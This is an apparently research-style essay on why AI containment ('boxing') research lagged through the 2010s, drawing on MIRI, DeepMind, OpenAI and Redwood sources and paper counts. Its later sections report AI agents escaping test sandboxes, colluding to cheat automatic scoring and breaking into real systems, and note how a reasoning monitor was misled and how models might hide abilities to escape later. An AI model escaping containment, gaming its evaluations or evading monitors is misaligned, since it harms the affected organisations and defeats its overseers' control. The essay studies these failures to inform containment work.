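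Leike and colleagues cautioned that an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple gridworld is unlikely to be safe in a complicated environment, but that passing proves little. In the absent-supervisor test, for example, the agent is told whether anybody is watching, whereas a more capable agent might work that out for itself and behave well only during tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarised the older view that powerful optimisers find extreme solutions, so tests on weaker systems can't reliably predict what they will do. People who accepted that argument had little reason to build gridworlds or to test boxes on weak agents. DeepMind's researchers thought such tests were worth running anyway, but they used them to study goals and incentives.

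### DeepMind's 2018 scheme

In September 2018, DeepMind started a blog about its safety research. The first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted the field's technical problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Juric and colleagues used the same categories for their publication counts. They described specification as defining what a system is for, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling it while it runs.

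Assurance is the part most relevant to containment. The gridworlds paper had only two categories, specification and robustness, which both concern how an agent is designed and trained. It classed interruptibility as a specification problem. Juric and colleagues put interruptibility under assurance, alongside research on explaining an AI's decisions. A sandbox also fits under assurance, because it controls a running system regardless of the system's goals. By 2018, then, DeepMind had a way of describing safety that included containment as an ordinary part of the work. This does not show that anyone was working on every topic that fit under assurance, including containment.

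### How many people there were

By Farquhar's estimates, the three companies together had the equivalent of four to seven full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, no more than MIRI alone. DeepMind had the largest group. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team, out of a staff of about 55, consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks.

Farquhar's headcounts stop in 2016, and the later evidence is less direct. The gridworlds paper of November 2017 had eight authors, all at DeepMind, though some may have spent only part of their time on safety. By 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest producers of technical safety papers in Riedel and Deibel's database. The teams had evidently grown, but paper counts and author lists are not a reliable measure of how many staff they had in 2019.

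Each lab had few safety researchers in 2016 and could cover only a handful of topics, so the absence of any one topic is weak evidence of the lab's priorities. The shortage of researchers explains less about 2019, when the labs were publishing regularly and still had no prominent containment project. By then, their views about what was worth studying mattered more.

### Why they chose these problems

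Amodei told Wiblin that "you can't really research AGI now because we can't build an AGI," which sounds like the untestability explanation. He proposed finding a testable present-day problem that resembled the future one. For instance, an agent trained in one video game and moved to another could stand in for an AGI trained in a simulation and then released into the world. He accepted that the results might not carry over, but he trusted long chains of untested reasoning even less. He thought problems unique to very powerful systems could wait, because he doubted that anybody could identify them yet.

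The same method would have worked for containment. A weak agent in a real sandbox is at least as similar to a strong agent in a better sandbox as a racing game is to the world. OpenAI even had suitable software in Universe, a platform that let agents play thousands of online games and carry out tasks in a web browser. Amodei had hoped to use it for safety experiments, but OpenAI was scaling the project back by mid-2017 because the agents' connections to the games were too hard to coordinate. This kind of engineering was difficult even for a lab with $1 billion available, and a container for machine-learning software would have needed a lot of it.

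Another of Amodei's criteria counted more strongly against containment. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports that he wanted safety research to be valuable as machine learning in its own right, by making new tasks possible. His main example was the labs' joint project on human preferences. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a neural network learned from their choices what to reward. OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been very hard to specify by hand. The research made the system both safer and more useful. A sandbox does not help a system do anything new, and Babcock's group worried that it would hinder the system.

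MIRI had picked problems that mathematicians would enjoy, and the labs similarly picked problems that counted as good machine learning. Containment is mostly computer security, which was neither group's speciality. When Wiblin and Harris asked Leike about making AI systems robust, he compared the security of neural networks to that of the early internet, when "everyone had all their ports open". But he meant people attacking AI systems, not AI systems attacking the computers around them.

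Reputation probably mattered as well. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, described four White House meetings on AI that summer at which researchers kept insisting on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei thought that most machine-learning researchers associated AI safety with machines rising up against their creators, and he and his co-authors deliberately avoided scenarios about superintelligence. Most writing on AI boxes, from Yudkowsky's games to Yampolskiy's papers, was about superintelligence. If MIRI did discourage the labs from working on containment, it most likely did so by tying the subject to a scenario they wanted to keep out of their papers. That effect would have come from MIRI's public arguments about superintelligence, and could have happened without any research on agent foundations.

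Leike and colleagues also argued that an agent seeking reward has a reason to become more robust, because robustness helps it earn more, but no reason to correct a mistake in the reward itself. They concluded that specification problems probably deserved more attention. They did not apply this reasoning to containment, but it implies that containment should have ranked high too, since an agent has no reason to repair a flaw in its containment and may have a reason to exploit it.

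DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli saw safety in a way that left even less room for containment, a separate safeguard for when the design has failed. 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with him by comparing AI to a bridge, where keeping the bridge standing is central to the whole design and not a job for a few "bridge not falling down engineers".

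## What researchers remember

Grant records and papers rarely show that somebody wanted to study containment and dropped the idea, but the people involved might remember it. What they said before 2020 is more useful than what they said later, when they knew how AI had developed and which research had succeeded, and many had a reputation or a programme to defend. None of the accounts below comes from someone who proposed a containment project before 2020 and was turned down. Two people were discouraged, but others told them that containment would fail, not that agent foundations mattered more.

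### What MIRI's researchers said at the time

MIRI's most direct explanation of why it did so little on boxing is a forum comment from 2014. Soares had posted the *MIRI research guide*, a reading list for people who wanted to join MIRI's work. A critic thought a dangerous AI could be as little as 5 to 20 years away and objected that MIRI should be working on boxing. The critic was also annoyed that the guide left out the sixty-year history of people writing AI programs.

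Soares, then one of MIRI's three full-time researchers, replied that most boxing research would be premature because people knew so little about what the first AGIs would look like. Some of it was already possible, and he said MIRI was doing part of that under the name of corrigibility. MIRI's decision theory was also relevant to boxing, because an oracle that wants a high score might manipulate its programmers into asking easier questions, depending on how it evaluates its own decisions. Soares agreed that further boxing research would be worth doing but expected it to be more speculative than the tiling work, MIRI's research on how an agent can trust its successor.

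His first reason is the untestability explanation, and his second is that the neglect was partly a matter of labels. The third comes closest to crowding out, since he ranked boxing below the tiling problem, a central problem of agent foundations, when MIRI had three people to assign. But he probably would not have moved those three to boxing even without the tiling problem, because he thought most boxing research was premature. He was 95% confident that AGI was between 5 and 150 years off, with an average of about 50, and wanted MIRI to be ready in 20 to 30. On that timetable, researchers had time to learn what they would need to contain before they worked on boxing.

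The critic also proposed building an AI that could not do anything irreversible. Soares answered that he would not want a machine to forcibly stimulate his brain's pleasure centres just because it believed it could undo the effect. The critic's other proposal was to give the AI no "effectors", meaning no way of acting on the world, so that nobody would have to predict its behaviour. Soares gave the usual reply that an AI could still act through its hardware and the people who talked to it. He did see promise in an AI that cares only about the result of an abstract calculation, not the physical world, and he acknowledged that this area needed work that MIRI was not looking at.

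Soares warned readers that the guide was not meant to argue for its topics. It presented MIRI's conclusions to people "already extending us significant charity", and papers with the arguments were forthcoming. A newcomer could therefore have started on Löb's theorem before reading any case for preferring it to containment, which is how crowding out through prestige might begin. But MIRI also encouraged its recruits to think about the wider problem. At the October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Muehlhauser said he was starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses boxing, and was bringing in people from MIRI's technical workshops.

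MIRI's researchers seem to have thought boxing was useful. In a forum discussion from around 2013, one participant wrote that almost everyone at MIRI and FHI considered it a good thing, though many would say it was not enough on its own. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that this was common sense in computer security. He wrote that designers should build an AI they would trust with an open internet connection, then keep it in the box they would use for one they did not trust. Each important part of a safety plan, in his view, should have two safeguards, either of which would be enough if the other failed. Somebody objected that this sounded like patching a bad design, since a proof that either the AI or the box was secure would make the other unnecessary, and was told that redundancy did not count as patching.

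This advice assumed there would be a box secure enough to hold an untrusted AI, but nobody was building one. Perhaps MIRI's researchers expected security engineers to build one when it was needed.

In a Future of Life Institute talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor explained why she studied limited agents. The agenda she presented was based on the assumptions that future AI would resemble the machine learning of the time, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that researchers could already make progress on an AGI that carries out particular tasks. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the untestability explanation and with what Soares had said about boxing two years earlier. Around March 2016, Taylor had come to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine-learning systems. She later wrote in a personal statement that she was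 no longer working on the agenda.

MIRI was looking for more people to study limited agents, not turning them away. Malo Bourgon, one of its managers, told a forum in late 2016 that two new research fellows would both work mainly on agent foundations, so he hoped the next couple would join the machine-learning side.

### Whether the safety community dismissed boxing

Around 2022, a forum user asked why people had given up on boxing. The user argued that a box might slow a superintelligence down even if it could escape from any box. By analogy, the chess program Stockfish would beat the user a hundred times in a row playing without its queen, but would usually lose if it also played without its rooks.

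Another user answered with a short history from memory and warned that they had not been very involved for long. By their account, Yudkowsky won two secret box games, the community then mostly stopped talking about boxing, and nobody pressed the AI companies to box their systems. OpenAI had just tested an AI that could browse the web. If the community had cared about boxing, it could have demanded that the system always run inside a virtual machine and fetch web pages without sending anything back, and that OpenAI explain how it knew nothing could leak out.

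A third user called this history inaccurate, saying that most people agreed no box would hold an AI for long if its abilities kept growing, but disagreed about whether to use one anyway in the hope of gaining a few months or even years. The user thought it reasonable to keep AIs off the internet.

The reply fits the older evidence better. The participant in the 2013 discussion said much the same about MIRI and FHI, long before the argument about AIs that browse the web. The first history also miscounts Yudkowsky's games and omits the Future of Life Institute's 2015 survey and the 2017 containment guidelines, which both recommended work on containers. But only a few people made these recommendations, and the companies' safety researchers did not take them up. It is fair to say that the community never campaigned for boxing.

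The argument resumed in 2023, after OpenAI connected ChatGPT to other online services. One participant thought a strong push for boxing might have delayed that step by a year or two, but admitted that nobody could know. The same participant found it strange to complain that the companies had not boxed their AIs when "no one ever said 'this needs to happen'". Someone else called not promoting boxing the community's largest failure so far, but conceded that the companies would probably have resisted because they wanted the most capable systems possible. A third person blamed Yudkowsky for treating any flawed safeguard as worthless, when it might still slow an AI down or give warning of trouble.

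Everyone in these later exchanges already knew that companies were connecting their models to the internet. In 2014 no company had a general-purpose assistant to connect, so campaigners would have had to ask for limits on a product that did not exist. In hindsight, people can easily mistake the lack of a campaign for a decision against one.

Both sides of the dispute could also be right about different things. People can agree that a safeguard is worth having and still leave the work to somebody else, especially if they think the safeguard will only hold for a while. Little research on boxing would then get done, whether or not anyone worked on agent foundations.

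### Two people who were discouraged

In one older forum thread, a user who had been on the site for less than ten days suggested controlling a smarter-than-human AI by deceiving it, and other users voted the post down heavily. A longer-standing member explained that the idea was one of the "naive security measures that fail spectacularly" against such an AI, and compared it to a group of ten-year-olds trying to trick a brilliant adult manipulator. The member also called the reaction "brutal" and said that people could have discussed the idea fruitfully in another thread.

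The other case is from around 2022, too late to explain the shortage before 2020. A participant in the 2023 argument had proposed training a general AI on data that did not mention people or computers, then testing it in a sandbox. Its owners could sell harmless products such as games and simulated landscapes, while alignment researchers studied the AI safely and wiped its memory as needed. Worried safety researchers replied that the plan might gain a little time but would not work for the most intelligent systems, which would recognize the simulation and escape. When the participant suggested using that time to speed up alignment research, the researchers said this sounded risky and that it would be better not to try. A few months later, according to the participant, they decided that the plan was reasonable compared with what companies were actually doing. The participant told the story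 as a comic dialogue, so the researchers' words are probably not exact.

In both cases, people argued that no box would hold a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had made that argument in 2002, more than ten years before MIRI turned to mathematics. The argument could have put people off containment even if nobody had studied tiling agents.

Some people may have accepted the argument without examining it. One forum user noticed that most people who "understand" the alignment problem seemed to give boxing almost no chance, but had never seen a convincing case for that much pessimism. The usual discussions, including the one in *Superintelligence*, showed only why simple boxes fail, and people then assumed that the whole approach was a dead end. If Yudkowsky's box games had the same effect, as *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* suggests, then the community did give containment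 less consideration than it deserved, but because of a famous argument and a famous game rather than competition from agent-foundations research.

These two cases probably understate how often it happened. Someone who suggested containing an AI, got a cold response and moved on to other work would have had little reason to write a history of the field years later. Most of the recollections are by people who stayed in the field and found its priorities acceptable.

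### Ngo's account of a starved programme

Contrary to the usual complaint, Richard Ngo thinks agent foundations was itself badly short of support after 2015. In *What just happened?*, the second in his 2026 series of posts about what had gone wrong in AI alignment, he argues that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research replaced the earlier approach and helped the three leading AI companies build more powerful systems.

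According to the first post, this began with Karnofsky, who heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but did not take them seriously for about eight years, largely because few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. When he started funding the field through Open Philanthropy, he gave much more to OpenAI and university groups than to MIRI. Ngo thinks Karnofsky was again judging by prestige, and that MIRI deserved far more money for its early insight into the problem. He also thinks these choices made MIRI a small, niche part of the field it had founded and changed what people meant by "AI alignment".

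If Ngo is right, agent foundations was losing ground to machine learning research in the years when others suspect it held containment back. His account also weakens the case for crowding out, though he does not make this point himself. Karnofsky had criticised MIRI in 2012 for overlooking "tool" AI. From 2015 he had more money to give than anyone else in the field and no wish to follow MIRI's lead, yet there is no sign that he used it to build up containment research.

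Ngo acknowledges that he has an interest in this story. He now does agent-foundations research, though he took it up only about two years before writing. In his first five years in AI safety, he was fairly dismissive of it and worked as an engineer, a doctoral student in philosophy and a forecaster. He joined DeepMind in 2018, so his account of the grants of 2015 to 2017 is an interpretation of public documents, not a memory. He does remember that most of the researchers he met there that year regarded the company's stated aim of building AGI as eccentric. Containing an AGI would have seemed at least as eccentric to them.

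Wei Dai objected in the comments that Ngo was too kind to it. Wei Dai said that MIRI had planned for years to have a small team, potentially with just one philosopher, build a self-improving Friendly AI, and that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai pointed to statements from around 2013, which MIRI had not clearly withdrawn until much later, and to a remark Taylor made after 2016 about MIRI recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. Wei Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was moving to the idea of a limited, task-directed AGI.

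The part about Taylor is second-hand, and Wei Dai was recalling it about a decade later. Wei Dai also has a stake, having criticised MIRI's plans when most of the forum supported them. But the plan itself suggests another reason for neglecting containment. A team that intends to build the first superintelligence, and to make it trustworthy from the start, has less need for containment than someone who expects a careless company to build one first. Ngo defended the plan, arguing that it would fail gracefully because it called for understanding agents better before building anything.

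Another comment came from an early contributor to agent foundations, who came up with the main result in a paper on how programs can cooperate by proving things about each other. This person saw little connection between agent foundations and the AIs that companies were now building. They described the subject as "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to say whether it deserved money or prestige. The comment deserves some weight because it goes against the contributor's own interest. It also suggests that some people joined the field because they enjoyed it, and they might not have worked on sandboxes if the mathematics had not been there.

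There was less money and less mathematical work at the start than the later dispute might lead readers to assume. A research associate of the Singularity Institute from around 2010 recalled joining in the hope of working on the mathematics of decision theory, but finding less of it than expected and a great deal of email about saving the world. The associate left later that year.

Further down, commenters argued about whether theory can come before working machines. One gave the example of the steam engine, which came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt had relied on his friend Joseph Black's discoveries about heat to design a better engine, though Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist. In the second account, engineering and science advanced together, which suggests that people could have built crude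 containment boxes for weak AI systems in the 2010s and learned from them, without a finished theory or a superintelligence to test them on.

### The 2023–24 interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, nine said it had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, such as those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Four applied a similar criticism to the research itself, mostly to older work, and two singled out MIRI's reliance on idealised agents such as AIXI. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that the theory-only projects of the past "did not work that well" and expected the same of the current ones.

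Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, defended the older research. He said theory was the best researchers could do then, because nobody had a highly capable, general-purpose model to experiment on. By the time of his interview, he thought the best work was all empirical, but said empirical work had looked "way less good three, four years ago", which would be around 2020.

This is the clearest statement of the untestability explanation by anyone who worked at MIRI, but Hubinger was defending theory in general. The lack of capable models explains why people proved theorems instead of running experiments, but not why so few of the theorems were about oracles or boxes. DeepMind's gridworlds also showed in 2017 that simple experiments on restricted systems were possible, although Hubinger could reasonably reply that people learned less from them than they would from experiments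 on a modern language model.

There is little about containment in the criticisms of theory either. McLean's themes from the answers on past mistakes include insularity, poor communication, closeness to the AI companies and neglect of government policy, but not neglect of boxing. People who wanted more experiments in the 2010s did not necessarily want experiments on boxing.

Four people thought that many in the field deferred too much to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship". Someone in the discussion of Ngo's post said that much of what they themselves wrote in the 2010s was repeating other people. Such deference would have made the leaders' doubts about boxing more influential than the arguments deserved. But Christiano did not share MIRI's faith in agent foundations, so following the leaders did not always mean following MIRI.

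McLean did not choose the 17 at random, and counted only people who raised a point without being asked about it, so the other eight may also have agreed that the field was too theoretical. Nobody then at MIRI took part to answer the criticism. McLean had approached several people there, but none was available. One of the critics, Adam Gleave, ran FAR.AI, the research organisation where McLean worked. Ngo was also among the 17, so the interviews and his later posts are not fully independent sources.

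### How few people there were

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Buck Shlegeris and Greenblatt look back on the 2021 founding of their non-profit, Redwood Research. Shlegeris had earlier worked on MIRI's main technical project. As he remembers it, for people worried about AI safety at that time "there was basically MIRI", along with some academics and graduate students. Even the students who feared an AI takeover usually had supervisors who did not, or who had not thought much about the arguments.

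Taken literally, this is too narrow. DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing more formal safety papers than MIRI by then, and Shlegeris recalls competing with the newly founded Anthropic for staff. He seems to have meant that few groups took the risk of an AI takeover as seriously as he did. He also has some reason to remember the field as empty, since he was starting a new organisation in it. But he openly discusses Redwood's mistakes, including initially overstating one result, so he does not seem to be telling the story to flatter himself.

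He said so little work was going on that a small team could have picked up many easy and useful projects, which supports the explanation that the field had too few researchers. A researcher who began a doctorate in machine learning in the mid-2010s had a similar impression. Strangers at conferences would politely say that trying to stop AI from killing everyone was "cool", then describe their own work on an unrelated algorithm. Anyone in such a department who wanted to study either containment or Löb's theorem would have had trouble finding a colleague.

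Shlegeris also recalls that by 2021 MIRI had more or less given up on its main technical research. So any hold agent foundations had on newcomers was weakening just as language models were becoming good enough to experiment on. Redwood's first project was a filter meant to stop a language model from ever describing an injury, however hard people tried to trick it.

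## What happened once capable models existed

If containment research was held back by a lack of systems to contain, it should have grown soon after capable language models appeared. If agent-foundations research was crowding it out, it should have grown as MIRI lost influence. Both changes happened within about five years, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart by when containment research grew.

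### The dates side by side

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and the much more capable GPT-3 in 2020. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

Soares was referring to the search for a new basis for optimization, which MIRI had started in 2017 alongside its older mathematical work on agent foundations. The older work continued, and MIRI chose two new mathematical frameworks as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's framework concerned how to divide a situation into an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's concerned how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration might be false.

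MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, over three times Farquhar's forecast for 2017. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020. MIRI also remained pessimistic about most of other people's alignment proposals. So if its money or opinions had been holding back containment research, they could still have been doing so in 2021.

The closest successor to containment research is AI control, the study of how people can use a model safely even if it is working against them. Redwood Research is the main organization working on it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a timeline published in 2026, dates Redwood's founding to June 2021 and its formal control agenda to 2023.

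| Year | Language models | MIRI | Research on restricting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | GPT-2, then GPT-3 | Gives up its main project but continues agent foundations | Theory of oracles and a boxed myopic agent |
| 2021 | | Looks for a new strategy | Redwood opens, and first works on a filter for violent text |
| 2022 | ChatGPT, in November | | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | | Redwood sets out its control agenda |
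| 2024 | | Moves from technical research to communications and policy | |
| 2026 | Agents leave their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic | | OpenAI trains its strongest models offline and keeps testing their containment |

Control research therefore began about three years after GPT-3 and a year before MIRI gave up technical research. The simple explanations predict neither gap. Crowding out fits the timing better if it worked by occupying people. Shlegeris, whom MIRI's 2020 update lists among its researchers, helped to start Redwood the following year, and MIRI reported that some of the staff from its failed project were leaving. But that project was engineering, so its staff had not been working on agent foundations.

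### The 2026 conference count

The fullest count of recent safety research is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model read each paper's title and abstract, labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, and assigned each of these to one of 17 subjects. It put papers on fairness, on false statements by models, and on the reliability of ordinary systems in other classes.

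| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences' rapid growth accounts for little of the increase in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2019 share of accepted papers, there would have been about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers more than tripled while the total number of accepted papers rose by about a third.

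Other counts show the same timing. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, again with the steepest rise between 2023 and 2024. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, used a much broader definition of safety and found that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in the last year, but still made up only about 2% of all AI research.

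This is growth in safety research as a whole, and restricting AI is a small part of it:

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 | 28.2% |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) | 584 | 25.1% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
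| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Eight other subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities and scheming | 178 | 7.6% |

There was no category for containment, oracles or interruptibility. Control and monitoring together had 62 papers, or 2.7% of the total. Adding safeguards raises this to 261 papers, or 11%, but that category also includes filters that stop people from misusing a model, which is a different problem. On the narrowest count, agent foundations still had three times as many papers as control, years after more practical research had supposedly replaced it.

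The nine control papers probably understate how much people worked on control. The researchers warned that much safety work appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, and that their count measures how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. Papers on isolating software would also tend to go to computer security conferences, which the researchers did not cover. However, AI companies' own publications suggest that control was slow to catch on at the companies too. A reader of *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a review from around 2024, noticed that its dataset contained no papers on control.

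The count also shows that most of the new authors came from outside the community that MIRI had helped to build. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that the researchers could check had one. The new authors also had capable models to work with. If only MIRI's influence or a lack of models had kept people away from containment, many of these authors should have taken it up. They mostly chose interpretability, training methods and attacks on models, which are closer to ordinary machine learning. DeepMind and OpenAI had made similar choices in 2016 and 2017.

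### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, had found a way to exchange messages and were helping one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

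The investigators studied a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why the containment failed.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026. Before each test, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

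These incidents strengthen the case that people could have practised containment much earlier. Anthropic wrote in September that it did not think the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In July it had listed ordinary precautions that might have prevented them, such as checking every connection before a test and watching the logs while it ran. An engineer could have learned to do both with the weak agents of 2016. The Future of Life Institute had asked in its 2015 survey for a container that would be hard to disable by accident. If the companies had used such a container for years, they would probably have found more of their configuration mistakes while the agents inside were harmless.

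But an open connection does little harm until something uses it. In NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, a July 2026 report on another OpenAI model, OpenAI said that its earlier models "would simply stop" when they reached the limits of a sandbox. The new one often looked for a way round them. A team that had tested its container on the earlier models would have seen them stop at the boundary and might have concluded that it was sound. Failures were also rare. The first three incidents Anthropic found involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a small experiment would almost certainly have missed them.

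Capable agents also failed in unexpected ways. Critics of boxing had worried that a clever AI would realise there was a real world outside its simulation. In the Anthropic incidents, the models instead tended to treat the real internet as part of a simulation. At first Anthropic thought the models had sincerely believed this, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In reruns, one model kept taking harmful actions even when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

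Theory had anticipated some of this. Armstrong and his co-author had warned in 2017 that two oracles might cooperate to get a message past their users, which resembles agents in separate sandboxes helping one another. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader wrote that people had predicted the general pattern long ago, but the reader had not foreseen details such as agents recruiting others that had nearly used up their budgets. Designers need both kinds of knowledge, because the general warning was a reason to block communication between agents and the details showed which safeguards needed the most attention.

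In another case that summer, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions during it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Better isolation technology would not have helped, because the testers had chosen not to isolate the model.

### Containment becomes testable

Within months, OpenAI was running experiments on containment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three barriers around the models OpenAI was training: sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

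The tests had already changed how OpenAI trained its models. After the Hugging Face attack, it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, from October, quotes OpenAI as saying that the testing agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services". OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its most advanced models with no internet access.

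Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed a prototype in 2017, but nobody could have tested it this thoroughly then, because the only attackers available were human experts. OpenAI can use attackers as capable as the models it wants to contain. The method still cannot show that a container will hold the next, stronger model, and a model might hide its abilities during a test so that it could escape later. But researchers can now find real faults, fix them and test again. The untestability explanation predicts that they could do this only once capable systems existed.

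Researchers can also test alarms that respond to what a model is thinking, the semantic tripwires that Babcock and colleagues had advised leaving for later. Anthropic has tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning by running them on records of its incidents. One type of monitor caught every incident except the most serious. It missed that one because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. Nobody could have discovered this weakness in 2017, when no model wrote out its reasoning in a form that could mislead a monitor.

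Anthropic also built tests of the sandbox boundary itself, including tasks that a model can complete only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox. In a recreation of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The design of these tests is close to a gridworld with a forbidden exit, which DeepMind could have built in 2017. But companies now have a direct reason to want the results, because they describe models the companies are about to release.

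Until that summer, they also had reasons to avoid strict isolation. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a security engineer explains that training at OpenAI needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI eventually reduced the burden by giving its models a large stored copy of web pages to use instead of the live internet.

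Babcock and colleagues had expected this resistance. The companies overcame it only after something had gone wrong. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident, along with signs that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking, had "added urgency" to its containment work.

### Why the delay is hard to explain

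In the simplest form of the untestability explanation, the turning point was GPT-2 or GPT-3. Papers take a year or two to write and publish, so the effect should have been clear by 2022, but the three conferences had only 48 safety papers that year. Safety research had also been growing before either model existed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds a rise from 2016 onwards and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning.

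A supporter of the explanation could reply that GPT-3 was the wrong kind of system. It wrote text on request, while a container is meant for an agent that acts over a long period and tries again when blocked. Such agents became capable enough to cause serious trouble only around 2026, and the companies responded within months. The point is reasonable, but it moves the date to fit what happened. It also doesn't explain why Redwood set out its control research agenda in 2023, before those agents existed. Redwood's researchers evidently thought they could learn something useful from weaker models.

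The crowding-out explanation has a similar problem with dates. A supporter could say the crowding out ended in 2020, when MIRI abandoned its main project, or in 2024, when it left technical research. Nearly all the growth in containment research came after 2020, but it had begun before 2024. MIRI still had money and continued its mathematical work after 2020, so only a fall in its standing could have ended the crowding out that year, and nobody has measured whether its standing fell.

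Money, staff and public attention all increased in the same years. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $128 million in grants for 2014 to 2019 and about $242 million for 2022 and 2023. Governments became major funders from 2023, and 24 new organisations started in 2024. The author warns that recent years are better documented than early ones, and that an announced government budget is not the same as a grant already paid. Still, the increase is too large for better records alone to explain, and a field with several times as much money would probably have grown even if nothing else had changed.

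Money does not explain which subjects grew, however. Redwood received $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, more than three times what MIRI had received in general support from 2016 to 2019. It received another $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived charity. Yet the conference count includes only nine papers on control, compared with 657 on interpretability, though the timeline lists just over $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. Companies paid for much of the interpretability research from their own budgets, which the timeline leaves out. University researchers could also take it up easily, because they needed only a model whose insides they could examine.

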